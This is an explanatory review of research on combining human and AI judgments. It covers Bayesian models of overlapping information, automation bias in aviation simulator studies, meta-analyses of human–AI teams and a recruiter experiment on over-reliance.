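With assistance, a person combines the AI's opinion with their own rather than accepting or rejecting finished work. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) ask when this improves the decision. In their model, the person estimates an uncertain quantity, such as the value of a house. An appraiser starts with general knowledge of local prices, inspects the house, and then sees an AI estimate based on sales records.

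In the model, each source of information has a precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. General knowledge has precision τ0, the person's own information τH and the AI's information τA. The precisions of independent sources add, and the expected squared error, or loss, is one divided by their sum. The loss is therefore 1/(τ0 + τH) for the person alone and 1/(τ0 + τA) for the AI alone.

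The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If the AI's estimate uses 20 equally informative facts about the house and the appraiser already knows 9 of them, λ is 0.45.

Amin and colleagues assume that the person ignores this overlap, an error called correlation neglect. If the appraiser and the AI both raised their estimates because of the same new kitchen, the appraiser treats the AI's higher figure as fresh evidence and counts the kitchen twice. The assisted person's loss is then

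1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA

The first part is the loss the person would have if all the information were independent. The second part is a penalty that grows with overlap, both because the AI adds less new information and because the person counts more of the evidence twice.

The effect is easiest to see when the person and the AI are equally good. If τ0, τH and τA are all 1, each has a loss of 0.50 alone. The table compares an assisted person who accounts perfectly for the overlap with one who ignores it.

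| Overlap (λ) | Person or AI alone | Assisted person who allows for overlap | Assisted person who ignores overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.500 | 0.420 | 0.433 |
| 0.67 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.482 |
| 0.85 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.522 |

The AI is equally accurate in every row. In the first two rows, even the person who double-counts does better with the AI than the person or the AI does alone, which is called complementarity. In the last row, the AI's new information could have reduced the loss by 0.019, but double-counting adds 0.042, so the person would have done better without the advice.

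### How good the AI has to be

A weaker AI can still help. The assisted person beats the unassisted one whenever the AI's precision exceeds

(τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1)

If the person already has less than half of the AI's information, this threshold is negative and any informative AI helps, however weak. If the person already has more than half, a weak AI makes the decision worse. When τ0 and τH are both 1, an AI with half the person's precision helps only if the overlap, λ, is below 0.625. Laboratory studies of automated aids have suggested a fixed minimum reliability of about 70%, but in this model the minimum depends on the overlap.

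The same formula applies when an AI that matches a junior advises a senior. If the senior's precision is 2 and the AI's is 1, the advice helps as long as λ is below two-thirds. The formula also applies to human advisers, so a junior who has read only files the senior has read could also make the senior's decisions worse.

The AI alone beats the assisted person once its precision exceeds a second threshold, which Amin and colleagues call the automation threshold:

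[τH − 2λτ0 + √((τH − 2λτ0)² + 8λτH(τ0 + τH))] / 4λ

This is the point at which the harm from the person's misuse of the advice starts to outweigh the benefit of their own knowledge. With τ0 and τH at 1, the point is about 1.55 when λ is 0.45 and 1.10 when λ is 0.67. An employer who removed the person at parity in these cases would act too early, because the person still knows useful things that the AI doesn't.

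When λ is above 0.75, the person's knowledge and the AI's are so similar that combining them badly is worse than using the better of the two. The employer should then rely on whichever is more precise. Parity is the correct point to switch from the person to the AI only when their knowledge overlaps this much.

The 0.75 cutoff is a special case of ½ + τH/(2(τ0 + τH)), which rises with the person's expertise. The cutoff is 0.9 for someone whose own information is four times as precise as general knowledge, and 0.6 for someone whose information is only a quarter as precise. Replacing a person with an AI that only matches them is therefore easier to defend when the person adds little to what everyone knows, which may describe some new employees but few experienced ones.

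A better version of the AI won't necessarily reduce the overlap. If it draws more facts from the same sources, the share that is already familiar stays roughly the same. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss. Adding a new source of data, such as a sensor, could also change the overlap.

### Two weak signals of a rare disease

An adviser no more accurate than the person they advise can be very valuable when the two make independent errors. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. Among a million patients, either one alone flags 700 sick people and 9,990 healthy ones, so a flagged patient has only a 6.5% chance of being sick. If both flag a patient, the chance rises to 83.1%, because both flag 490 of the sick patients but only about 100 of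 the healthy ones.

If a doctor treats only patients who are more likely than not to have the disease, neither flag alone would change any decision, but the two together would. Even if the AI were noticeably worse than the doctor, flagging only 50% of sick patients and 2% of healthy ones, a patient flagged by both would still have a 64% chance of disease.

The 83.1% figure is correct only if the doctor and the AI make errors independently. If both flags came from the same misleading blood test, the second would add no information and the chance would still be 6.5%. A doctor who ignored the overlap would put the chance at 83.1% and might treat a patient who was very likely healthy.

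### What the model leaves out

The person in Amin and colleagues' model makes only one mistake and knows exactly how precise the AI is, so the model leaves out automation bias and unwarranted distrust. It also leaves out time and effort, which people may reduce as an AI improves. Squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, but missing a cancer usually does more harm than ordering an unnecessary scan.

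The paper concludes that as AI improves, automation eventually does better than a person using AI advice, but this holds only if people never get better at using that advice. In the same model, a person who allowed for overlap perfectly would always add something. The paper leaves measuring overlap in real work to future research, so an employer can't yet look up λ for insurance claims or contract review.

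In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had people and image classifiers label distorted photographs. The correlation between a person's judgments and a classifier's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people, so a classifier gave a more independent second opinion than another person did. But pairing a person with the weakest classifier did not always beat pairing two people.

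*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models resembled one another more than they resembled human experts in which questions were hard for them, even though models learn from human writing and might be expected to share more of people's mistakes. This suggests that an AI can be a useful second opinion for an expert, and that adding a second AI to the first helps less.

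### Why confidence can't settle disagreements

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that any fixed rule for combining a person's and an AI's predictions on yes-or-no questions will sometimes be less accurate than the less accurate of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same one. This holds even when both are calibrated, meaning that the predictions each makes with 90% confidence come true 90% of the time. The result therefore applies to the natural rule of following whichever is more confident.

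In an invented example, a person and an AI review the same 125 insurance claims, and each estimates the chance that each claim is valid.

| Number of claims | Person's estimate | AI's estimate | Claims actually valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 15 | 40% | 40% | 10 |

Both are calibrated. Each gives a 90% estimate to 100 claims, of which 90 are valid, and a 40% estimate to 25 claims, of which 10 are valid. If each approves only the claims it rates above 50%, each gets 105 of the 125 right, or 84%. Following whichever is more confident about each claim gets only 95 right, or 76%, because the more confident one is wrong every time they disagree. Averaging the two estimates does no better.

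An insurer that had kept records of these disagreements could do much better by rejecting every claim on which the two advisers disagree. It would get 115 claims right, or 92%. The theorem implies that this rule, too, would do worse than both advisers on some other set of claims, so the insurer has to learn from its own cases which rule works.

The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't show how often combinations fail in practice. As an exception, combining is safe when one party normally decides and the other overrules only when completely certain. Being 95% sure is not enough, because that confidence may not hold in the cases where the other party disagrees. According to Peng and colleagues, combining judgments can work more broadly if the two parties' errors are independent or if there is data on how the two behave together.

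Yáñez and colleagues' results illustrate the value of such data. The study tested neuroscience experts and versions of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, on telling real research abstracts from copies with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts. The researchers then combined the judgments of humans and models, using a statistical formula fitted to past answers to weight each judgment by its confidence. Adding a human made every team of models more accurate, even though the human was the least accurate member.

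In that study, a computer combined the answers, so the result doesn't show that an expert would have improved just by seeing the model's answer. When the researchers removed the confidence ratings, teams with a human no longer consistently beat teams of models. The researchers also chose models only slightly better than the experts, because a far superior model might leave a human with nothing to add. An AI well above its human baseline may therefore gain little from a human partner, even when a formula combines their answers.

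### Building an AI for the cases people hand over

An employer can avoid combining judgments by having a person decide some cases and delegate the rest to an AI without reviewing them. But the person can sort cases only by what he or she can see, and so has to treat cases that look alike in the same way. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) study what kind of AI works best under this limitation.

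The paper's example is an AI agent that books flights. If users always book business trips themselves because they know their company's rules, the designer should stop trying to make the agent good at business trips and concentrate on personal ones. The agent's average performance on all trips may fall, but its performance on the trips it actually books will rise.

In a numerical example, the person can distinguish four equally common types of case. The person always knows the right answer for one type but lacks the information to choose well for the other three. The AI has that missing information but can't tell which of the four types a case is. The table shows average losses, so lower is better. The AI-alone figures and the person's average follow from the paper's grid of right answers.

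| Design of the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person and AI dividing the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average on all cases | 204 | 202 | 54.5 |
| Best on the cases the person hands over | 204 | 268 | 5.3 |

The first AI performs at almost exactly the same level as the person, and the second is clearly worse. An employer applying a parity test would choose the first and have about ten times the loss they would have had with the second. The second AI performs terribly on the type of case the person finds easy, but this doesn't matter because the person never hands those cases over.

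Greenwood and colleagues proved that finding the best design is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large instance quickly. A developer can instead retrain the AI repeatedly on the cases that users hand over. This process can settle on an inferior design, although it came close to the best one in simulations of simpler problems with many features. A developer that wants users to delegate as much as possible may build an AI that gives them worse results.

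Dividing the cases works only if the person knows where the AI is better. Greenwood and colleagues assume that people learn this from experience and leave out the reluctance or excessive trust that real users may feel. If the person in the example handed over every case, the specialized AI's loss would be 268, higher than both the all-round AI's 202 and the person's own loss when working alone.

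## Laboratory studies of people using imperfect automation

Many of the calculations so far depend on *c*, the share of an AI's errors that a reviewer catches. Psychologists have measured something close to it since the early 1990s, mostly with people flying simulated aircraft. The automated aids in these experiments were simple alarms and advisers rather than modern AI, but the experiments measured human attention, which probably hasn't changed much since.

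In a typical experiment, a participant steers with a joystick while watching several gauges for faults. An automated aid monitors the same gauges and reports any fault it detects. The researchers set the aid's reliability (the share of cases in which it is correct) and make it fail a few times, either by missing a real fault or by giving a wrong instruction. Participants usually know that the aid is imperfect and can check the gauges themselves, so they could catch its failures. A comparison group does the same work without the aid.

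### Better overall, worse when the aid fails

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest figures. Eighty students, half of them with an automated aid, each dealt with 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six, so it was 88% reliable. The researchers told students that the gauges were always right but that the aid was sometimes wrong.

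Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the gauges contradicted them, and nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions.

The table breaks down the average number of correct responses. The unaided figure for the last type of event follows from the totals.

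| Type of event | Number of events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid stays silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid gives a wrong instruction | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better than students without it. This is augmentation with almost no complementarity, because anyone who always followed the aid would have scored 88. The result emphasized in the published abstract, that students without the aid did better, is true of the events the aid got wrong.

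The aid was slightly more accurate than the average unaided student, so it would have passed a parity test. Whether it was worth using depends on how harmful the mistakes were. The aid added 11.2 correct responses on the events it got right and removed 6.2 on the others. If a mistake on the events it got wrong did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on the events it got right, the students would have been better off without the aid. The same figures suggest that a less reliable aid would have needed to be right roughly 80% of the time to do no harm overall, if students had behaved the same way with it.

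Students underestimated the aid's accuracy, so too much faith in it doesn't explain these results. The aid was 94% reliable both at announcing events and in its instructions, but students put both figures at about 82%. Students who made more of these errors were more likely to agree that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges.

In a second experiment, Skitka found that 48 pairs of students did no better than 48 students working alone. The co-pilot in each pair shared responsibility for monitoring but also had multiplication problems to solve, much as a reviewer at work has other things to do. Displaying "Verify" beside every instruction didn't help either, nor did telling students that they had to verify. Teaching them beforehand about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but it didn't reduce the number of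 unannounced events they missed.

### Professional pilots

Pilots in a simulator have also acted on a false automated warning, so such errors are not limited to students, who have little at stake in a psychology experiment. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which present flight information on computer screens, in simulated flights with similar opportunities for error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator and received a false message that an engine was on fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire.

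In a questionnaire afterward, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. They knew the right rule but hadn't applied it, so an employer can't be sure that reviewers will check an AI's work just because they say they would.

In a study that Aviation Today mentions, 75% of crews with equipment that automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists. Experience may not protect people. Mosier's group later found that experienced pilots were more likely to miss events that triggered no automated alert, and radiologists at every level of experience have made similar errors when given AI advice.

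### Why rare failures are harder to catch

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) showed that people can become complacent about an automated aid even when it makes many mistakes. Their participants steered, managed fuel and monitored engines, while an automated system was supposed to detect and fix engine faults. Participants whose system had constant reliability caught about 33% of its failures, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability caught about 82%. The complacency largely disappeared when participants had only the engines to watch.

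In Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), the automation failed only once in a session. People doing several tasks often missed the failure, and did so more often when it came late in the session than early on. This setup is closer to reviewing a good AI agent, whose first serious error may come after weeks of acceptable work.

When an aid is more reliable, its remaining errors are harder to catch, partly because checking becomes less rewarding. A person who checks every case does about ten checks for each error found if the aid is wrong 10% of the time, but about a thousand if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. With the more reliable aid, the person will reasonably start to spend that time on other work, and also gets less practice at recognizing the aid's errors.

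Schuler and Yang, in *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*, measured how closely people's behavior follows an aid's reliability. They pooled up to 68 data points from eight publications and counted how often people followed an aid without cross-checking. When the share of alarms that were real rose by one percentage point, the share that people acted on rose by about 0.8 points. When the share of the aid's silences that were justified rose by one point, the share that people accepted rose by about 0.9 points. These figures describe how readily people follow an aid without looking at the underlying data, so they don't measure how well people review its work.

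This adjustment is sensible, but it can cancel much of the benefit of a better AI. As in Lijo's model, the work may become faster without becoming more accurate.

### Misses and false alarms

Two aids can be equally reliable even though one misses real problems and the other raises false alarms. People learn to keep watching the gauges if an aid has missed problems, even when it is quiet. False alarms lead them to respond slowly, or not at all, when the aid sounds.

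In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) compared the two in a study of 39 student pilots flying a simulated drone. The pilots had to reach targets, inspect them with a camera, look for camouflaged objects and watch gauges for system failures. One group had no aid, one had a perfect alarm and two had alarms that were 60% reliable. Workload was high when a system failed while the pilot was inspecting a target.

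| Measure | No aid | Perfect alarm | 60% reliable, mostly false alarms | 60% reliable, mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

When the pilots weren't busy, even the bad alarms helped them detect every failure and respond more than twice as fast. When they were busy, they did much worse with the same alarms than with none. An employer who tested an AI with unhurried reviewers could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who tested it on a normal working day.

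Eye-tracking suggested why the two bad alarms hurt performance in different ways. Under high workload, pilots whose alarm often missed failures looked at the gauges about 4 seconds after it sounded, as quickly as those with the perfect alarm. Pilots whose alarm often sounded falsely took 16 seconds. But the pilots with the miss-prone alarm spent 19% of their time looking at the gauges during quiet periods, compared with 13% for pilots with no alarm, even though the alarm was supposed to save them that effort.

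The groups were small and each pilot faced only ten system failures, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Another experiment, Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, favored the opposite kind of alarm. Student pilots steered while an alarm that was 75% reliable warned of possible collisions. They made more accurate judgments and steered better when the alarm produced four false alarms for every miss than when it produced equal numbers of each. The results may differ because it becomes easier to judge whether two aircraft will collide as they get closer, so a pilot who responds slowly to a doubtful alarm may judge it better.

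For an AI agent, the equivalent choice is how often it stops to flag a problem. If it flags too much, its reviewer may get into the habit of approving everything, and a careful reviewer will have to read everything if it flags too little. Knowing that an agent is as accurate as a junior professional isn't enough to predict which problem its reviewer will have.

### The 70% crossover

It would be convenient to have a single reliability above which an aid is worth using. Wickens and Dixon looked for one in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), which pooled 20 studies of aids that diagnose a situation, for example by signaling whether a fault is present. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, list the conditions for including a study, though they count only 16 studies that met them:

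1. Participants could see all the raw data that the aid used.
2. The study compared an imperfect aid with no aid.
3. The report gave enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability.
4. Participants had experienced the aid's errors in training, or at least knew that it made some.

The studies yielded 35 data points, each pairing an aid's reliability with how much better or worse people performed with it than without it. Wickens and Dixon fitted a straight line to these points. Performance with an aid improved as its reliability rose, but below a reliability of about 0.70, an aid was on average worse than none. Reliability mattered more when people had another task to do at the same time.

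Bad aids probably did harm because participants kept using them, even though they could have ignored them and read the gauges. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may continue to depend on an aid below the threshold even when they would do better without it.

The crossover is a useful warning, but it is much less precise than it sounds. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more rigorous method and 12 studies, and estimated the crossover at 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.72. That interval includes values below 0.5, where an aid is wrong more often than it is right. Wickens and Colcombe put the crossover at around 0.75. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, people whose alarm was only 68.75% reliable still did better at monitoring than people with no alarm, though they had to pay more attention and did relatively worse on another task.

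### What counts as reliable

The reliability figure depends on which cases the evaluator counts. In an invented example, software checks 1,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 20 are on course to come too close. It detects 16 of the 20 and raises 24 false alarms. It classifies 972 of the 1,000 pairs correctly, so its reliability is 97%. But most of those are pairs that nobody would have worried about. If the evaluator leaves out the 956 pairs that correctly triggered no alarm, the software is right in 16 of the remaining 44 cases, or 36%. Software that never raised an alarm would score 98% by the first count and zero by the second.

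Rein and colleagues ran into this problem when they evaluated real software for air traffic controllers. The software's reliability was above their confidence interval when they counted a large set of cases where it correctly gave no alert, and below the interval when they counted none of those cases. They concluded that controllers would have to help decide which cases were worth counting. The same problem arises with an AI agent that screens invoices for fraud. If 1% of invoices are fraudulent, an agent that approves everything is 99% accurate.

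The 0.70 crossover also comes from studies in which the person could see all the information the aid had. In Amin and colleagues' model, a person with time to read everything would have an overlap of 100% with such an aid. The model then predicts that the aid helps only if its precision exceeds the person's. In practice people are too busy to read everything, so the real overlap is lower. The 0.70 figure gives little guidance about an AI agent that searches records its reviewer will never open.

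The figure comes from comparing people who had an aid with people who didn't. The calculation leaves out whether the aid is more accurate than the person, so it can't show that the two are equally good. An aid that is 75% reliable might be far worse than an expert, about equal to a junior and better than someone with no training, yet it would be above the crossover for all three. The research therefore gives some support to using AI as an adviser even when it is clearly worse than a person, but none to using "70% accurate" or "as good as a junior" as a general rule.

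### Failing to follow a better aid

Besides depending too much on poor aids, people underuse good ones. Wickens and Colcombe summarize evidence that people with an aid more accurate than themselves do better than they would alone, but worse than if they had always followed its recommendations. Some reject such an aid altogether. In a 1999 experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of college students chose to ignore an automated aid's decisions.

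One possible reason is probability matching, the habit of following an aid as often as it is right. Suppose 90% of an aid's alarms are real and a person has no other information. Acting on every alarm would be right 90% of the time. Acting on a random 90% of alarms would be right only 82% of the time, because out of every 100 alarms, the person would act on 81 of the 90 real ones and ignore just one of the 10 false ones. Schuler and Yang's results are consistent with probability matching.

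Overruling a better aid makes sense if the person has information that the aid lacks, and an employer may want people to keep doing it for that reason. But a person who overrules a superior AI without such information makes the results worse. In Skitka's first experiment, the students with the aid did at least as well as its 88%, but one might have expected them to do far better because they could also consult gauges that were always correct.

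### Aids that choose the action

The more of a task an aid takes over, the harder it becomes for a person to step in. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares this to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. An aid can draw attention to information, interpret it, recommend an action or carry the action out. The degree of automation is how much of this work the aid does.

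In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues ranked the aids in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated the correlation with performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. As automation increased, people performed better at routine work (average correlation 0.51) but worse when the automation broke down and they had to take over (−0.34). They also tended to understand less of what was going on, though this effect was weaker.

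The trade-off was sharpest between aids that interpret a situation and aids that choose what to do about it. In experiments that compared the two, the correlations were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure comes from very few experiments, and most participants in the meta-analysis were students. Still, the results suggest that an agent that summarizes a contract's risks leaves its user better prepared for its mistakes than one that recommends whether to sign.

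Wickens describes an experiment in which participants moved a simulated robotic arm by hand, followed a line on the screen showing the best path, or let an autopilot follow the line. The automation worked perfectly for six trials, but on the seventh the line led into a table. The autopilot gave the best results in the first six trials and the worst in the seventh. Following the line by hand also improved performance in the first six trials, and it did little damage in the seventh.

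Better information may reduce the damage without giving up the benefits. In a second experiment, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The aid was perfect for several blocks, then gave advice that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. Performance fell on this first failure, but much less among participants who had an extra display of the aircraft's altitudes, which let them see the new conflict for themselves. An AI agent's explanation of its own recommendation wouldn't necessarily help in the same way, because the explanation could contain the same mistake.

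### Noticing that an aid has become worse

In the studies so far, the aids failed on particular cases. An AI can also become less reliable in general, for instance after an update or when the cases it handles change, and its users may get no warning. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how large such a decline must be before people report it.

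Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was initially either 75% or 90% reliable. After a training phase, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked its individual outputs over 100 trials and pressed a button if they thought it had become worse. They had a 50% chance of reporting a decline by the end if the aid fell about 4.6 points from 90%, or 2.5 points from 75%.

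The full results are less clear than this finding, which seems to add to the evidence that people trust a good aid for too long. The table gives the chance that a typical participant would report a decline within 100 trials, calculated from the paper's fitted model.

| Actual decline | Aid initially 75% reliable | Aid initially 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
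| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People with the weaker aid were more likely to report a small decline, but they also raised more false alarms. People with the better aid distinguished somewhat better between a real decline and none, but they were slower to report small declines, which matters if each additional error has serious consequences.

Limited time with the aid was a bigger obstacle to noticing a decline in its reliability than trust was. Under the model, a typical participant had only about a 14% chance of reporting even a 10-point decline within 20 trials, whichever aid they had. Part of this difficulty is statistical and would affect anyone. An aid that is still 90% reliable makes 15 or more errors in 100 trials about 7% of the time, so 15 errors don't prove that its reliability has fallen to 85%.

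These participants were also unusually well placed to notice a decline. They knew the aid might get worse, had the job of watching for it, and checked individual results. A reviewer who has stopped checking an AI's work sees few of its errors, and so would have almost no evidence if it got worse. An organization that delegates would do better to test the AI regularly on cases with known answers than to wait for its staff to notice.

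## Experiments pairing people with AI on general work

Since 2020, researchers have also run hundreds of experiments in which people work with modern AI on tasks closer to office work, such as spotting fake reviews, screening job applications and writing advertisements. The experiments that also measured how well the AI did alone are the most useful for judging whether matching a junior professional is the right threshold.

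### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments scored performance differently, the researchers converted each difference into Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

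People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on average, but worse by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. An employer who already knew which was better would, on average, have got a higher score by using only that one. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so this is mainly evidence about AI assisting people.

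Statistical tests showed no sign of publication bias in the comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone. They did show signs of it in the comparison with people alone, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high. Combinations did worse by 0.27 on tasks where people chose among fixed options, and better by 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks was not, because only 34 effect sizes came from such tasks.

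Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular job. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth keeping if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

### When the person is better than the AI

The results depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with.

| Experiments | Person with AI, compared with the person alone | Person with AI, compared with the better of the two |
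|---|---|---|
| All | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| Person better than the AI | Same as next column | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | +0.74 | −0.54 |

People who worked with an AI that was better than them improved a great deal but still did much worse than the AI alone. People who worked with a weaker AI also did better than they could alone.

One set of experiments shows both patterns. The researchers kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same and changed only the task.

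| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation fits this explanation. If the person and the AI made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. People working with the AI came close to 95% on the birds. On the reviews, where people alone were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, they could not tell which of the AI's answers to reject and did worse than if they had accepted them all.

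This suggests that the junior threshold doesn't account for who will use the AI. A senior professional may gain from the advice of an AI that matches a junior because the senior is better at the task, but a junior with the final say over the same AI doesn't have that advantage. The meta-analysis only sorts experiments by whether the person or the AI was better, so it can't show how much better the person has to be to benefit.

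### Whether newer AI changes the pattern

Most of the AI systems in these experiments were not generative. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, notes that when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, people paired with AI no longer did worse than the better of the two alone. People might have been getting better at working with AI, or AI might have been getting easier to work with.

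In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the analysis, covering only generative AI and using AI agents to find and read the papers, and found the loss again. By October 26, 2026, the update included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without outlying experiments. The estimate of the loss is based on only 54 experiments, because few researchers tested the AI by itself. An AI from a different company checked samples of the agents' work and found no wrong numbers in 30 papers, but that check was small, as were the human checks.

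The update casts some doubt on the most encouraging result from 2024, making it less certain that a skilled person benefits from a weaker generative AI. People again gained a lot over working alone when the AI was stronger than they were, but not when they were stronger than the AI. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task, but comparing separate experiments can't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

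The experiments may also underestimate what people could achieve with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and only 10 of the papers told participants whether their answers were right. When participants saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, people working with AI scored 0.31 below the better of the person or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above it, but the uncertainty range included zero. No study randomly assigned feedback, so other differences could explain this. The result also helps only employers who can tell staff the right answer soon after they decide, which is easier for a disputed invoice than for a hiring decision.

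*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people and generative AI can do better together than either does alone. People alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. They did considerably better with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and people using the stronger GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone. The two models' own scores were far apart, but the scores of people using them were much closer. Users also improved on questions that the AI couldn't answer by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers. An AI's score alone can therefore be a poor guide to how much it helps people.

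### Why a better AI might make people worse

In Huang and colleagues' model, a better AI can lower accuracy because workers delegate to it to save effort. Dell'Acqua models a similar effect in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* and tests it on recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter decides whether a job candidate is good. The AI gives each candidate a score, *s*, between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to have high scores and poor ones low scores, and a number *k* measures how sharply the AI separates them. If half of all candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with score *s* is good is

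*s*^(*k*−1) / [*s*^(*k*−1) + (1 − *s*)^(*k*−1)]

When *k* is 1, the score is useless and the chance that a candidate is good is always 50%. As *k* rises, the chance moves closer to 0% or 100%. The recruiter can follow the score or put effort into examining the application, which always leads to the right decision. If the effort is worthwhile only when it prevents at least a 10% chance of a mistake, the recruiter examines every candidate whose chance of being good is between 10% and 90% and follows the AI on the rest. The table shows the results for AI systems of different accuracy.

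| AI's accuracy alone | Applications decided without examination | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 75% | 20% | 99.0% |
| 85% | 51% | 98.4% |
| 95% | 84% | 99.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Improving the AI from 75% to 85% accuracy makes the decisions slightly worse, because the recruiter stops examining many applications that the AI still sometimes gets wrong.

The model assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right, which implies that distrusting the AI can never do harm. That is false if the AI is better than the recruiter. Dell'Acqua notes that in a more realistic version, where effort improves accuracy but doesn't make it perfect, a better AI could still lower accuracy over some range.

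### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software job, and paid them an average of about $40 an hour plus a bonus for accuracy. They had to pick candidates on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so there was a right answer for every candidate.

Recruiters were randomly assigned to work with no AI or with one that was right 75% of the time, 85% of the time, or always. Those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each decision, and the results come from the other 32. The analysis excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

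| AI's accuracy | Decisions that followed the AI | Time per application | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 s | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% | 53% | 30.2 s | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% | 74% | 18.8 s | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Perfect | 85% | 18.8 s | 84.8% | 7.84 |

All three groups with AI scored higher than the group without it, although the 85% group's advantage was not statistically significant. Some popular accounts get this wrong, including Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which describes recruiters with high-quality AI as making worse decisions than those with no AI.

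The share of correct decisions was one percentage point higher in the group with the 75% AI than in the group with the 85% AI, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference was clearer but still borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments) on the confidence-weighted score, which gives more credit for being confidently right and less for being confidently wrong.

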